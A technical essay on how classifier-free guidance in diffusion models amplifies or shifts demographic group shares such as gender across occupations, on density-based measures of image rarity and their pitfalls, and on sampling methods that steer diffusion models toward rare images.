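Bradley and Nakkiran calculate the effect of guidance on bell curves. In their first example, the unconditional distribution has variance 2 and the conditional one has variance 1. With guidance strength w = 4, the product formula gives a variance of 0.40, but the stochastic sampler produces 0.28 and the deterministic one 0.125, even with perfect scores and infinitely fine steps. Without guidance, the two samplers would produce the same distribution.

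For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact result. The density of a finished image x is proportional to

p(x)^(1−w) · p(x | c)^w · exp(−½ w(w − 1) · A(x))

where A(x) adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that led to x, weighted by the rate at which the forward process adds noise. An image loses density if its path ran through regions where the two scores disagree strongly. The simple odds formula leaves this factor out, so the real change in a group's share can be larger or smaller than it predicts.

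When groups differ only in weight, guidance can move images between them only while the noise is strong enough for the groups to overlap. Once the groups separate, the score near each one barely depends on its share, so the two scores that guidance combines are nearly the same.

In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) follow an image through denoising when a prompt has one large mode and one small one. At high noise, the conditional score points toward the average of the modes, which lies nearer to the large one, and guidance strengthens this pull. As the modes separate, images in one region can still reach the small mode. The size of that region does not depend on the guidance weight w, but few images are left in it. Near the end, guidance draws the images in each mode closer together, which reduces variety in details such as pose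 and texture.

In this account the majority always gains. This is consistent with the odds formula because Jin and colleagues model the unconditional distribution as a single bell curve that is equally dense at both modes. That corresponds to an unconditional share of 50% for each group, so the majority for the prompt is also the group that the prompt makes more common than usual.

An experiment by Roos and colleagues shows that the odds formula can fail badly. They trained a model on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour 90% of the time. The colour for nines was grey, so grey was far more common among nines than among digits in general. The formula predicts that guidance will make grey even more common among nines. But at a high guidance scale (13 in the convention used here), the model produced no grey nines. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes an image's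 colour away from the average colour of all the images, which is also grey, and toward pure colours such as red and green. Guidance can therefore remove even the most common feature of a class if that feature is close to the unconditional average.

### Separating guidance bias from model bias

Kim and colleagues divide the gap between a group's share and its target into two parts:

share at w − target = [share at w − share at a reference scale] + [share at the reference scale − target]

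They call the first bracket guidance bias and the second model bias. The reference scale for an ordinary model is w = 1. When the target is the training share, model bias measures how much training added to the imbalance, and guidance bias how much the sampler added.

The first experiment used coloured digits, where the digits stood for occupations and red and green stood for two genders. In the data, the share of red rose in even steps across the digits, from 20% to 80%. Without guidance, the shares in the output were within about 2 percentage points of those in the data. The gap grew as the guidance scale rose, and about two-thirds of that growth came between the two lowest scales. The odds formula predicts a similar slowdown. If a digit is red 20% of the time in the data, its red share should drop to 6% at w = 2, so it can't fall much further at higher scales.

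The next experiment guided the same diffusion model with two classifiers, one trained on the original digits and one on a copy of the dataset with the colour shares reversed. The two classifiers pushed the shares in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that the guidance, rather than a general bias toward the majority in the diffusion model, determines the direction of the shift, though only for a small model of coloured digits.

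One study of text-to-image models generated portraits for 25 occupations, using four prompt templates for each, and labelled gender with CLIP. It compared a low guidance scale with a high one to test whether the gender that holds most US jobs in an occupation made up a larger share of the portraits at the high scale.

| Model and scales | Workforce majority | Pairs in which it gained | Average gain in those pairs |
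|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, w = 1.5 to 7.5 | Men | 75.0% | 8.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3, w = 1.5 to 7.5 | Women | 70.8% | 5.2 points |
| FLUX.2, w = 1 to 5 | Men | 96.2% | 18.2 points |
| FLUX.2, w = 1 to 5 | Women | 39.6% | 13.1 points |

In FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale increased the share of men in 50 of the 52 occupation-template pairs for occupations where men hold most of the jobs, but it increased the share of women in only 19 of the 48 pairs for occupations where women do. The odds formula may explain this difference, because it predicts that guidance leaves a group's share unchanged when that share equals the unconditional one. When Kim and colleagues plotted the share of women at the high scale against the share at the low scale, the fitted curve showed no change at 63% women for FLUX.2 and 61% for Stable Diffusion 3. The null prompt therefore seems to produce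 more women than men in both models, and guidance shifts any occupation with a smaller share of women than the null prompt toward men. By the formula, an occupation with 55% women at w = 1 would fall to 31% at FLUX.2's default scale of 4.

To check this explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the null prompt toward men. The no-change point moved to 50% for FLUX.2 and 52% for Stable Diffusion 3. The gap between how strongly guidance amplified male and female majorities narrowed from 8.2 to 4.7 points for FLUX.2 and from 3.8 to 0.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3. The null prompt's original lean toward women may explain an earlier result, that text-to-image models exaggerate male majorities more reliably than female ones. Kim and colleagues speculate that this lean is a side effect of developers rebalancing their training data or objective. If so, an attempt to make the models fairer led them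 to produce more men at the guidance scales people use. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because neither model's training data is public.

The gains in the table compare output at two guidance scales, not output with training data. Seshadri and colleagues did compare Stable Diffusion's output with its training data, but they used a fixed guidance scale. Some of the small amplification that remained after they matched the captions may therefore come from guidance rather than training.

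With more than two groups, the patterns are less regular, and knowing which group is largest is not enough to predict which will lose share. In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance increased the largest racial group's share for "author" but reduced it for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", two groups gained share at once.

### Guidance that leaves the shares alone

Kim and colleagues propose StayFair, a fix for classifier-free guidance that changes only the null prompt. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding. StayFair adds a multiple α of the direction that separates "male" from "female" to the null prompt's embedding. Since guidance subtracts the null prompt's score, moving the null prompt toward men pushes the output toward women. For each user prompt, a search over generated images finds the α that keeps the shares of men and women as steady as possible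 across guidance scales.

On FLUX.2, the share of women in an average occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points across the five guidance scales with ordinary guidance and by 8.4 points with StayFair. Measures of image quality and prompt match barely changed. Averaged over occupations, the largest departure from an even split at any scale fell from 44.3 to 36.0 points, which is still a split of about 86 to 14. StayFair keeps the shares close to those the model would produce without guidance, which can be very uneven.

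The search adjusts α for each prompt to flatten the same curve that the test measures, so the test favours the method. A fairer test for new prompts sets α from a lookup table, using ten trial images. On Stable Diffusion 3, the lookup table reduced the variation from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. A wrong α can make the imbalance worse.

Models already tuned for fairness have the same weakness, because the tuning usually targets one guidance scale. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for balance at w = 7.5 drifted by 19.3 points when the scale ranged from 2.5 to 12.5. StayFair reduced the drift to 9.4 points. Fine-tuning at randomly chosen scales reduced it to 12.0 points but raised the average imbalance from 14.1 to 16.5.

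For classifier guidance, the solution is to train the classifier so that its outputs have the same distribution for every group. Kim and colleagues prove that the group shares in the target distribution then stay the same at every guidance scale. Giving every group the same average output would not be enough, as the example with probabilities of 90% and 10% shows. Kim and colleagues tested the method on an unconditional model of CelebA faces, with scales from 0 to 13. When they asked for blond hair, the share of women varied by 39.2 points with an ordinary classifier and by 12.4 points with the new one. For smiling faces, it varied by 20.6 and 3.5 points.

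These results make ordinary guidance look worse than it is, because the range includes w = 0, where the request for blond hair has no effect. Blond people in CelebA are more often women than people in the dataset as a whole, so some of the increase in women comes from asking for blond hair at all. A sampler that prevented this increase would overrepresent blond men relative to the data, which may or may not be an improvement, depending on the baseline.

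### Step counts and added noise

Roos and colleagues varied the sampler's other settings while keeping the trained model fixed. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", used a deterministic sampler with between 6 and 250 steps, and labelled the portraits with a vision-language model. As the number of steps rose, women's share of the portraits fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. Each percentage comes from at least 673 portraits, so chance can't account for the difference. An automatic quality score stopped improving after relatively few steps, while women's share kept falling.

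They did not estimate the share of men in the training images for "lawyer", so this does not measure amplification. They suggest that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on, which scatter images away from the learned distribution and toward rarer features. If so, the results with many steps show more accurately what the model and its guidance produce, and the extra women at six steps come from those errors. A developer could still use fewer steps to reduce the skew, but the gain here is small, since even the least skewed setting gave about 95% men.

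In their smaller models, the step count mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise. They tested injecting noise at different noise levels in a model of digits in ten colours. Injecting more noise at levels between about 5 and 40 made each digit's usual colour more common, while injecting it from 0 to 5 or from 40 to 80 made almost no difference to the colour shares. In the one set of images they followed step by step, a digit's final colour became recognisable at a noise level of about 15. Above 40 the colour is probably not yet determined, and below 5 the model is only refining details. They didn't repeat this test on faces.

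One explanation is that fresh noise knocks images from one path to another, and they are more likely to land on a path to the common colour because there are more such paths. This explanation is incomplete, because with an exact score equal numbers of images cross in each direction. If a sampler makes the common colour more common as it adds noise, errors in its score or its steps must be upsetting this balance.

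They also trained models on BFFHQ, a set of faces in which almost all the young people are women and almost all the old people are men. Higher guidance scales again made these combinations more common in the output. The paper gives their share of the training data as 95% in some places and 99.5% in others, so whether a particular setting amplified the imbalance depends on which figure is right. On digits in two colours, where the training share is known, the output was less skewed than the data at low scales with few steps, and more skewed at high scales.

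### Other ways to guide with less loss of variety

Autoguidance keeps the user's prompt in both runs of the network but replaces the unconditional model with a weaker version of the conditional one, such as a smaller model or one that developers stopped training early. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between good and poor images of a lawyer, rather than between lawyers and everything else. In the odds formula, the weaker model's share takes the place of the unconditional share. For a model that shows women in 30% of its "lawyer" images, the results at w = 3 would be:

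| Reference for guidance | Share of women in the reference | Share in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Null prompt | 50% | 7% |
| Weaker model with the same prompt | 35% | 21% |
| Null prompt shifted to match the model | 30% | 30% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Kim and colleagues compared ordinary guidance, StayFair and perturbed-attention guidance, a relative of autoguidance that creates its weaker model by disturbing one layer of the network. With perturbed-attention guidance, the share of women varied by only 6.4 points across scales, but a standard score for how well images fit the prompt fell from 27.6 to 25.4. StayFair was nearly as stable and kept the score at 27.6. The comparison is rough because each method has its own range of scales.

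Limited-interval guidance applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels. Jin and colleagues recommend a related schedule that is weak at first, strong in the middle and weak at the end. In a test with w = 9 and ten steps, constant guidance had a Fréchet Inception distance of 39.0, compared with 28.4 for the limited interval and 30.3 for their schedule. Both alternatives also scored higher for diversity. With 20 steps, the limited interval's diversity advantage disappeared (1.202 against 1.201), while their schedule kept a small lead at 1.231.

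Jiang and Ma reach a similar recommendation from their exact formula. The rate at which the usual forward process adds noise varies about a hundredfold, so constant guidance has far more effect at high noise than at low noise. They propose a guidance schedule that evens out this effect and report a better balance of variety and quality on three versions of Stable Diffusion.

Condition-annealed sampling (CADS) leaves the guidance scale unchanged but adds noise to the prompt's embedding at the start of sampling and gradually removes it. The prompt therefore has little influence while the broad composition forms, and each group's share should move toward its share under the null prompt. If women appear in 30% of images for a lawyer prompt and 50% for the null prompt, CADS would increase their share, but it would reduce the share of a group that rarely appears under the null prompt.

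Feedback guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, adjusts the scale for each image as it forms. It assumes that the model's distribution for a prompt is a mixture of the true one and a small amount of the unconditional one, and subtracts the unwanted part. If that part were 15%, the value they chose for Stable Diffusion 2, the correct share of women among the lawyers would be

(0.30 − 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.85 = 26%

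Under this assumption, a fall from 30% to 26% corrects an error in the model, but a fall to 7% is far larger than that correction requires. Recall is the fraction of real images that resemble something the model generates. On ImageNet with a stochastic sampler, it was 0.73 for ordinary guidance, 0.75 for limited-interval guidance and 0.76 for feedback guidance.

Variety can also come from the starting noise. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) describes a way to choose that noise and reports more diverse images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at every guidance scale from 3.5 to 7.5. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) instead changes the training so that the sampler needs no guidance. In a two-dimensional example, its samples covered the data better than guided ones, which clustered in the middle.

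Except for the work of Kim and colleagues, these comparisons measure general variety, not the shares of social groups. A guidance schedule could restore variety in backgrounds and poses without changing the proportion of women. Starting guidance late should protect a group's share only if the group shown in the image is already determined by then. Since the step at which this happens differs between features and models, a developer would have to count the groups in the output at each setting.

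## Measuring how rare an image is

Counting how often each group appears requires a list of groups and a label for every image, but density measures require neither. They assign an image a high value if few images in a reference set resemble it. An auditor can look at the images with the highest values to see which features are scarce, including features that nobody thought to label. However, these measures can miss a small group, because its images do not always lie in low-density regions.

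### Distances between neighbours

Many density measures start from the distance between two images. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because two images with similar backgrounds come out close together even when their subjects differ, as Sehwag and colleagues found when they searched for near matches. Researchers instead run each image through a trained network, such as a classifier, and measure the distance between the network's internal features.

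The average k-nearest-neighbour distance is the mean distance from an image to the k images closest to it. Suppose k is 2 and five images have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The nearest neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2, both at distance 1, so its average distance is 1. The nearest neighbours of 10 are 3 and 2, at distances 7 and 8, so its average distance is 7.5.

This measure can mislead when some kinds of image vary much more than others. If we add four images with the values 100, 110, 120 and 130, their average distances are 10 or 15. All four then rank as rarer than the image with the value 10, even though they form a group and that image belongs to none. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around an image with the density around its neighbours.

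To calculate it, let r(o) be the distance from an image o to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance from p to o counts as at least r(o), which keeps very close pairs from distorting the result. The local density of p is 1 divided by the mean of these adjusted distances to its k neighbours. Then

LOF(p) = average local density of p's neighbours / local density of p

A value near 1 means that p lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours do. For the original five images, the results are:

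| Image | Average distance to two nearest | LOF | Distance to second nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 8 |

The images from 100 to 130 also have an LOF of 1, so 10 is now the only outlier.

*Rarity Score* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure for generated images. Each real image is the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. The Rarity Score of a generated image is the radius of the smallest ball that contains it. With the five real images above, a generated image at 1.5 lies in four balls, the smallest of which has radius 1, so its score is 1. An image at 6 lies only in the ball around 10, so its score is 8. An image at 30 lies in no ball and has no score, because Han and colleagues can't tell whether such an image is rare or broken.

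In one test, 10,000 generated faces were scored for rarity against 30,000 real ones from FFHQ. The lowest-scoring faces were clear, formal portraits, and the highest-scoring had colourful makeup or elaborate hats. Among generated wild animals, typical tigers scored lowest and pale lionesses were among the highest.

The ranking also depends on the network that supplies the features. With VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, many of the rarest faces had face paint. With DINO, which learns from images without labels, many of the rarest had unusual head angles. With CLIP, baby faces appeared among the least rare. Han and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features place babies close together because their faces are less distinctive than adults' faces.

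### The minority score

The Um and colleagues measure needs no separate reference set once the diffusion model is trained. It adds heavy noise to an image x₀, estimates the clean image x̂₀ in one step with Tweedie's formula, and takes the distance between the two, averaged over draws of the noise:

minority score(x₀) = E[d(x₀, x̂₀)]

One-step estimates of rare images move toward common ones, so rare images tend to score higher. In the two-value example at σ = 4, the squared distance averages about 12.8 for the rare value −2 and 0.07 for the common value +2.

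If d is the squared error, the score is proportional to the model's noise-prediction error on that image. Written in terms of the predicted noise ε̂, the one-step estimate is

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

Substituting xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε gives

x₀ − x̂₀ = √((1 − αₜ) / αₜ) · (ε̂ − ε)

and squaring and averaging gives

E‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² = ((1 − αₜ) / αₜ) · E‖ε̂ − ε‖²

The factor in front is about 40 at the noise level that Um and colleagues used for CelebA, and it doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every image. The scores of 12.8 and 0.07 come from a perfect denoiser, so a high minority score is not evidence that the model has learned an image badly. Um and colleagues suggest that rare images have larger errors because the network saw few of them in training, and this may be part of the reason.

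On CelebA, the lowest scores went to faces seen from the front, and the highest-scoring images included people with eyeglasses and hats, although the method had no access to labels for these attributes. In a test on brain scans, the researchers deliberately made one group rare by including only 30 of the 271 people with probable dementia, alongside 652 people without visible abnormalities. The highest-scoring scans tended to show brain shrinkage. In both cases the evidence is a selection of pictures, without a count of how many rare cases the score found or missed.

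The score works only at some noise levels, because the model reconstructs every image well when there is little noise and can't reconstruct even common images when there is too much. On CelebA, the score tracked average nearest-neighbour distance well at 90% of the way through the forward process, but poorly at 10% and 99%.

The score also depends on the distance used to compute it. With squared error, the 1,000 CelebA images ranked as rarest had an average brightness of 119, compared with 69 for the 1,000 ranked as most common. Um and colleagues therefore used LPIPS, a distance based on a network's features, in their experiments. Their figures still show a smaller gap in the opposite direction, with 103 for the rarest images and 131 for the most common, although they describe the result as independent of brightness. Anyone auditing faces with this score would need to check whether it also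 varies with lighting or skin tone. The equation linking the score to noise-prediction error doesn't hold for LPIPS.

### Why likelihood is a poor guide

Ranking images by the likelihood that a generative model assigns to them can fail badly as a measure of rarity. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per pixel value and new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, where lower means more likely. Over 3,072 pixel values, this difference makes the density of a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

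The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and with Glow models trained on CelebA and ImageNet. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log density.

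Diffusion models have a similar problem. Sehwag and colleagues found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates for 2,000 ImageNet photographs correlated poorly with both nearest-neighbour distance and LOF. They also tested DenseFlow, a model that computes exact likelihoods. It assigned 3.4 bits per pixel value to ordinary photographs, 2.8 to images the researchers had steered toward low density, and 1.2 to sketches, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Sketches had by far the highest likelihood even though they are very scarce in ImageNet.

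Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood. Their sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level, then stops adding fresh noise but keeps the full score term, which moves the image toward higher probability density. Stopping the fresh noise early produced blank images, and stopping it near the end produced blurry pictures. Stopping it in between produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, none of the ordinary samples they compared had a higher likelihood than the corresponding image from this sampler.

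Blurring a photograph of a face raised its likelihood in their tests, and stronger blurring raised it more. The likelihoods also had a 97% correlation with how little information each image contained, measured by the size of its compressed file. Six-sevenths of the 1,344 images in that comparison were blurred, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary photographs. Still, the result suggests that likelihood largely measures simplicity. A patterned headscarf or tightly curled hair could lower an image's likelihood just by adding detail, whether or not that feature is rare in the data.

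A model can assign its highest density to images that occupy so little volume that it almost never produces them. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, where the log density is 1,536 nats above that of a typical sample. But nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre, where there is far more volume.

The likelihood bound adds up noise-prediction errors over all noise levels, including the nearly clean ones at which the model fills in fine detail. A detailed image can therefore have a low likelihood even if its overall composition is common. The minority score probably avoids much of this problem by using a single, high noise level.

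Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe an image. Suppose that brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere and no value is rarer than another. Now store the same pictures using y = x². The change-of-variables formula divides the old density by the slope of the new scale, which gives

density of y = 1 / (2x)

A dark picture with x = 0.1 now has density 5, while a bright one with x = 0.9 has density 0.56. The dark picture appears nine times as common as the bright one, although the collection is unchanged. Changing the coordinates can change how pictures rank by density, but it doesn't change the share of pictures in a group, so 10% are still darker than x = 0.1. Distances between network features also depend on a choice of coordinates, though researchers choose features that reflect visible similarity better than pixels do.

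### Rare in a dataset or rare in the world

Park and Um object that most methods for generating rare images define rarity by a single generator's learned distribution. A dog on a white background may be rare in one training set but common elsewhere. They instead measure rarity using DINOv2, a network trained on a much larger collection of 142 million images, and a density estimate called JEPA-SCORE.

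*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) derives this estimate for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to turn altered versions of the same image into similar lists of features, while keeping the features of different images spread out. To spread the features evenly, the network must stretch regions where images are dense and compress those where they are sparse, so the density can be estimated from the amount of stretching.

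A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose that 90% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% between 1 and 2. To spread its outputs evenly over an interval of length 1, the network has to map the first group to a stretch of length 0.9 and the second to a stretch of length 0.1. The slopes of this mapping are 0.9 and 0.1, which equal the densities of the two groups.

For images, the slope becomes the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each feature responds to a small change in each pixel value. Its singular values σᵢ are the amounts of stretching in different directions, and

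JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σᵢ

A low score indicates a rare image. Balestriero and colleagues prove that the score recovers the log density, up to a constant, if training reaches its optimum and the features follow a bell curve in many dimensions. On artificial data with known densities, the score's correlation with the log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. They also applied the score to four large networks. In bird classes, flying birds scored higher than perched ones. Galaxy images, which are unlike the networks' training data, scored much lower than ImageNet photographs. The galaxy result is encouraging because Glow, an earlier model, assigned higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images of house numbers than to its own training data.

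JEPA-SCORE produced the CIFAR-10 ranking described earlier, in which birds made up 60% of the 25 rarest images and planes 24%. All the classes are the same size, so the score identified particular birds as rare, not a rare class. For their second list, which was spread over many classes, Park and Um ranked the images by average nearest-neighbour distance within the CIFAR-10 test set.

The comparison supports their objection less than it seems to, because the two lists use different formulas as well as different reference collections, and either could explain why the lists differ. Park and Um call the second list "generator-centric", but it is based on distances between real images, not on any generator's density. A cleaner test would apply the same formula to both collections.

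DINOv2's training images are also only a sample of the world, so a group that people seldom photograph or put online would count as rare even if it made up much of the population. The right reference for testing whether a model has made rare cases rarer is the model's own training data. A wider collection is useful instead for finding things that the training data lack or contain too often.

### Coverage of the whole distribution

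A rarity measure gives a value to one image. It can show that a model has produced an unusual hat, but not whether the model can produce all the kinds of hat in the data. Recall and coverage measure this for whole sets of images. Both use balls that reach each image's k-th nearest neighbour:

recall = fraction of real images inside at least one ball around a generated image

coverage = fraction of real images whose own ball contains at least one generated image

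If the real images are again at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, a model that generates images at 0.2, 1.1, 2.1 and 2.8 has missed the rare image at 10. With k = 2, the balls around the generated images contain the four common real images but not 10, so recall is 80%. Coverage is 100%, because the ball around 10 has radius 8 and contains the generated image at 2.1. An isolated real image can therefore count as covered even when the model has produced nothing like it.

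Recall has a different weakness, described by Han and colleagues, which is that isolated generated images can inflate it. If the model also generates a broken image at 30, the ball around it has radius 27.9 and contains the rare image at 10. Recall rises to 100%, although the model still makes nothing resembling the rare image. Coverage avoids this problem by drawing balls around real images only.

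Recall and coverage don't detect ordinary under-production well. If a group makes up 10% of the data and 1% of the output, a large enough sample of the output may still contain images near every real member of the group, so both measures could be 100%. They are better at detecting that a group has disappeared, but losing a group that makes up 1% of the data lowers them by at most one percentage point.

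The Vendi score measures variety within one set of images, without comparing it to real ones. It estimates the effective number of distinct images from the similarities between them. If a set contains two completely different kinds of image, with no variation within each, the score is 2 for an even split and about 1.38 for a nine-to-one split. The score depends on proportions, but it doesn't show which group's share fell, and a set that accurately reproduces uneven data gets a low score.

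### Auditing a model without labels

An auditor can test whether a model under-produces rare images by comparing its output with real images that were not used in training. The auditor measures how far each image in both sets is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, then finds the distance that only the rarest 5% of the real images exceed. About 5% of a faithful model's output should exceed it too. If only 300 of 10,000 generated images do, the model produces 40% fewer of these rare images than it should. Chance would explain a difference of only about 0.4 percentage points.

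Sehwag and colleagues made such a comparison on ImageNet and found, using average nearest-neighbour distance, LOF and their classifier-based estimate, that ordinary diffusion samples are distributed much like real images. To measure the extreme tail, Han and colleagues average the Rarity Scores of each model's highest-scoring images. StyleGAN2's top 0.1% scored higher than the top 0.1% of real faces, but that is only ten images.

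A model that copies training images will appear to produce fewer rare ones when rarity is measured by nearest-neighbour distance. An exact copy of the image at 10 is at distance 0 from the original and 7 from the next image, so its average distance is 3.5 instead of 7.5. Its Rarity Score is still 8. But the Rarity Score leaves out images that lie in no ball, which made up as much as about 30% of generated images at the settings Han and colleagues chose. If a model often renders rare features badly, those failures may be among the omitted images, so the auditor should report how many images in each set have no score.

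The audit has a more serious weakness with small groups whose images are closely packed. If a model of the earlier photograph collection stopped producing the passport photographs, its images would be rarer on average, and the audit result would improve. This may be a real problem for baby faces in FFHQ, which are presumably a small part of the dataset but rank among the least rare faces when measured with CLIP's features. A model that stopped producing babies could pass an audit based on those features.

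Losses and gains can also cancel out. If a model made fewer headscarves and more unusual hats, and both were equally far from their neighbours, the two distributions would match. If a network's features barely differ between two groups, they can't reveal a shift between those groups either. Sehwag and colleagues warn that classifiers can rely heavily on texture and background, so removing the background may greatly change an image's estimated density.

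Artefacts cause the opposite error. A malformed face has few close neighbours, so it scores as very rare on nearest-neighbour distance and LOF, and a model that produces more broken images may seem to produce more minority images. In the five-image example, a generated image at 30 has an average distance of 23.5, three times that of the genuinely rare image at 10. The Rarity Score excludes the image at 30 but would accept a broken image at 17, because the ball around 10 extends to 18.

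Someone therefore has to look at the images with the highest values before drawing conclusions about rare features. This takes much less work than labelling a whole dataset, and it may suggest which groups to count. Measuring how much each group's share has shrunk, or how far the output is from a chosen target (its fairness discrepancy), still requires group labels for a representative sample. A sample of only the images with the highest values would leave out the compact groups that the density measures miss.

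## Steering a model toward rare images

Generating many images and keeping the rarest works, but it is slow. Since 2022, researchers have instead changed the sampling process so that rare images come up more often. The earliest method needed class labels and two specially trained networks. Later methods removed such requirements, and the most recent one changes the model itself. Soobin Um worked on all of these methods except the earliest, so most of the comparisons between them come from Um and collaborators.

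### Moving away from the typical member of a class

Sehwag and colleagues start from a model that generates images of a requested class, such as "bald eagle". They run real images through a classifier and fit a bell curve to its internal features for each class. An image's hardness score is its negative log density under the curve for its class, so an eagle with unusual features scores high. At each sampling step, their program computes two gradients, scales them to unit length and adds them to the ordinary step:

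xₜ₋₁ = ordinary step + α · vₜ · u₁ + β · vₜ · u₂

Here vₜ is the variance of the fresh noise at that step. The direction u₁ raises the hardness score for the requested class relative to those for the other classes. The direction u₂ comes from a network that distinguishes real images from generated ones, and it keeps the result realistic when α is large. Both α and β were set to 0.5.

Steering saves the most time for the rarest images. To collect 5,000 ImageNet pictures with hardness scores between 280 and 320, generating images and discarding those outside the range would take 16.8 days on one processor, while steering takes 2.8 days. For scores between 200 and 240, the two approaches take about the same time.

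The steered images do not seem to be copies of the few rare training images. Their average distance to the nearest training image was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real images the model had not trained on. This rules out widespread copying but not occasional copies, since images in sparse regions lie far from their neighbours anyway. Sehwag and colleagues also inspected the 500 closest pairs by eye and found shared shapes and textures but no copies.

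Some steered images had nearest neighbours from a different class. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to poorly learned features in sparse regions, but the guidance may also contribute, because u₁ favours images that fit other classes better than their own. Stronger guidance sometimes changed only the zoom, lighting, viewpoint or background, making an image rare for reasons that have little to do with its subject.

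The method's main drawback is that it first needs class labels, a classifier that works on noisy images and, for ImageNet, 1.2 million generated images to train the network behind u₂.

### Conditioning on a level of rarity

Um and colleagues removed the need for labels. Their method, minority guidance, computes the minority score of every training image and sorts the images into levels of equal size. CelebA has 100 levels, so the top level holds the highest-scoring 1%. (Equally spaced scores worked badly as boundaries, because the top levels then contained too few images to learn from.) A classifier learns to predict the level from a noised image, and the sampler applies ordinary classifier guidance with a high level in place of a class:

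∇ log p(xₜ) + w · ∇ log p(level | xₜ)

With exact networks and w = 1, this samples from the part of the distribution in the chosen level. If eyeglasses appeared in 6% of all faces and 30% of the rarest tenth, a sampler that drew evenly from the top ten levels would put glasses on 30% of its faces, five times their share of the data. For CelebA, Um and colleagues drew from the top ten levels but used w = 4, which further favours the images that the classifier most confidently places in those levels.

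They measured success by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) between the generated images and the rarest real ones, meaning those farthest from their neighbours. A lower FID is better. They also computed recall against the same rare images, which numbered 10,000 for CelebA, 1,000 for the brain scans, and 50,000 each for ImageNet and for LSUN-Bedrooms, a collection of bedroom photographs.

| Dataset | FID, ordinary sampling | FID, minority guidance | Recall, ordinary sampling | Recall, minority guidance |
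|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 75.05 | 26.98 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| LSUN-Bedrooms | 62.83 | 41.52 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | 17.41 | 13.83 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Brain scans | 21.71 | 19.73 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Minority guidance gives a large improvement on CelebA. Guidance with a classifier trained on labels for baldness, eyeglasses, moustaches and hats did worse, with an FID of 51.66, probably because the rarest faces are unusual in many ways besides these four. An adapted version of Sehwag and colleagues' method came close to minority guidance on FID, at 27.97, and had better recall, at 0.42.

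On bedrooms, the generated images moved closer to the rare ones overall but covered fewer of them. The sampler targeted only the top 1% there, with w = 3.5, and strong guidance toward a narrow target tends to reduce variety. The classifier had also learned from only a tenth of the training images. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, training the classifier on a fifth of the images instead of all of them lowered recall from 0.63 to 0.56.

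The gain on brain scans is modest. The dataset had 13,640 image slices, about 4% of them from people with probable dementia. Higher levels produced scans with more visible brain shrinkage, and the method also did better when the comparison used features from a network fine-tuned on the scans. This evidence consists of pictures and image statistics, so it doesn't establish that the generated scans would help anyone diagnose dementia.

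For CIFAR-10, scoring the images and training the classifier took 23 minutes, and sampling took 0.15 seconds per image instead of 0.12. The computation required rises steeply with the size of the dataset.

### Using only the pretrained model

Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, estimate that the classifier requires 40 days of computing on one processor for a small version of ImageNet. Their method, self-guided sampling, does not need the classifier.

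The difficulty is that the minority score needs a clean image, and halfway through sampling there is only a noisy one. Um and Ye use the posterior mean as a stand-in. At a guided step, the program

1. estimates the clean image from the current noisy image xₜ;
2. adds heavy noise to this estimate and denoises it again in one step;
3. measures the distance L(xₜ) between the two estimates;
4. moves the image in the direction that increases this distance.

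As with the minority score, a large distance indicates rarity. Um and Ye interpret the result as sampling from a density proportional to p(xₜ) · exp(w · L(xₜ)), where w is the guidance strength. This has the same form as the reward-tuning formula, with rarity as the reward. If w · L is 2.3 higher for images with some feature than for other images, the odds of that feature rise tenfold. A feature in 5% of ordinary images would then appear in 34% of guided images.

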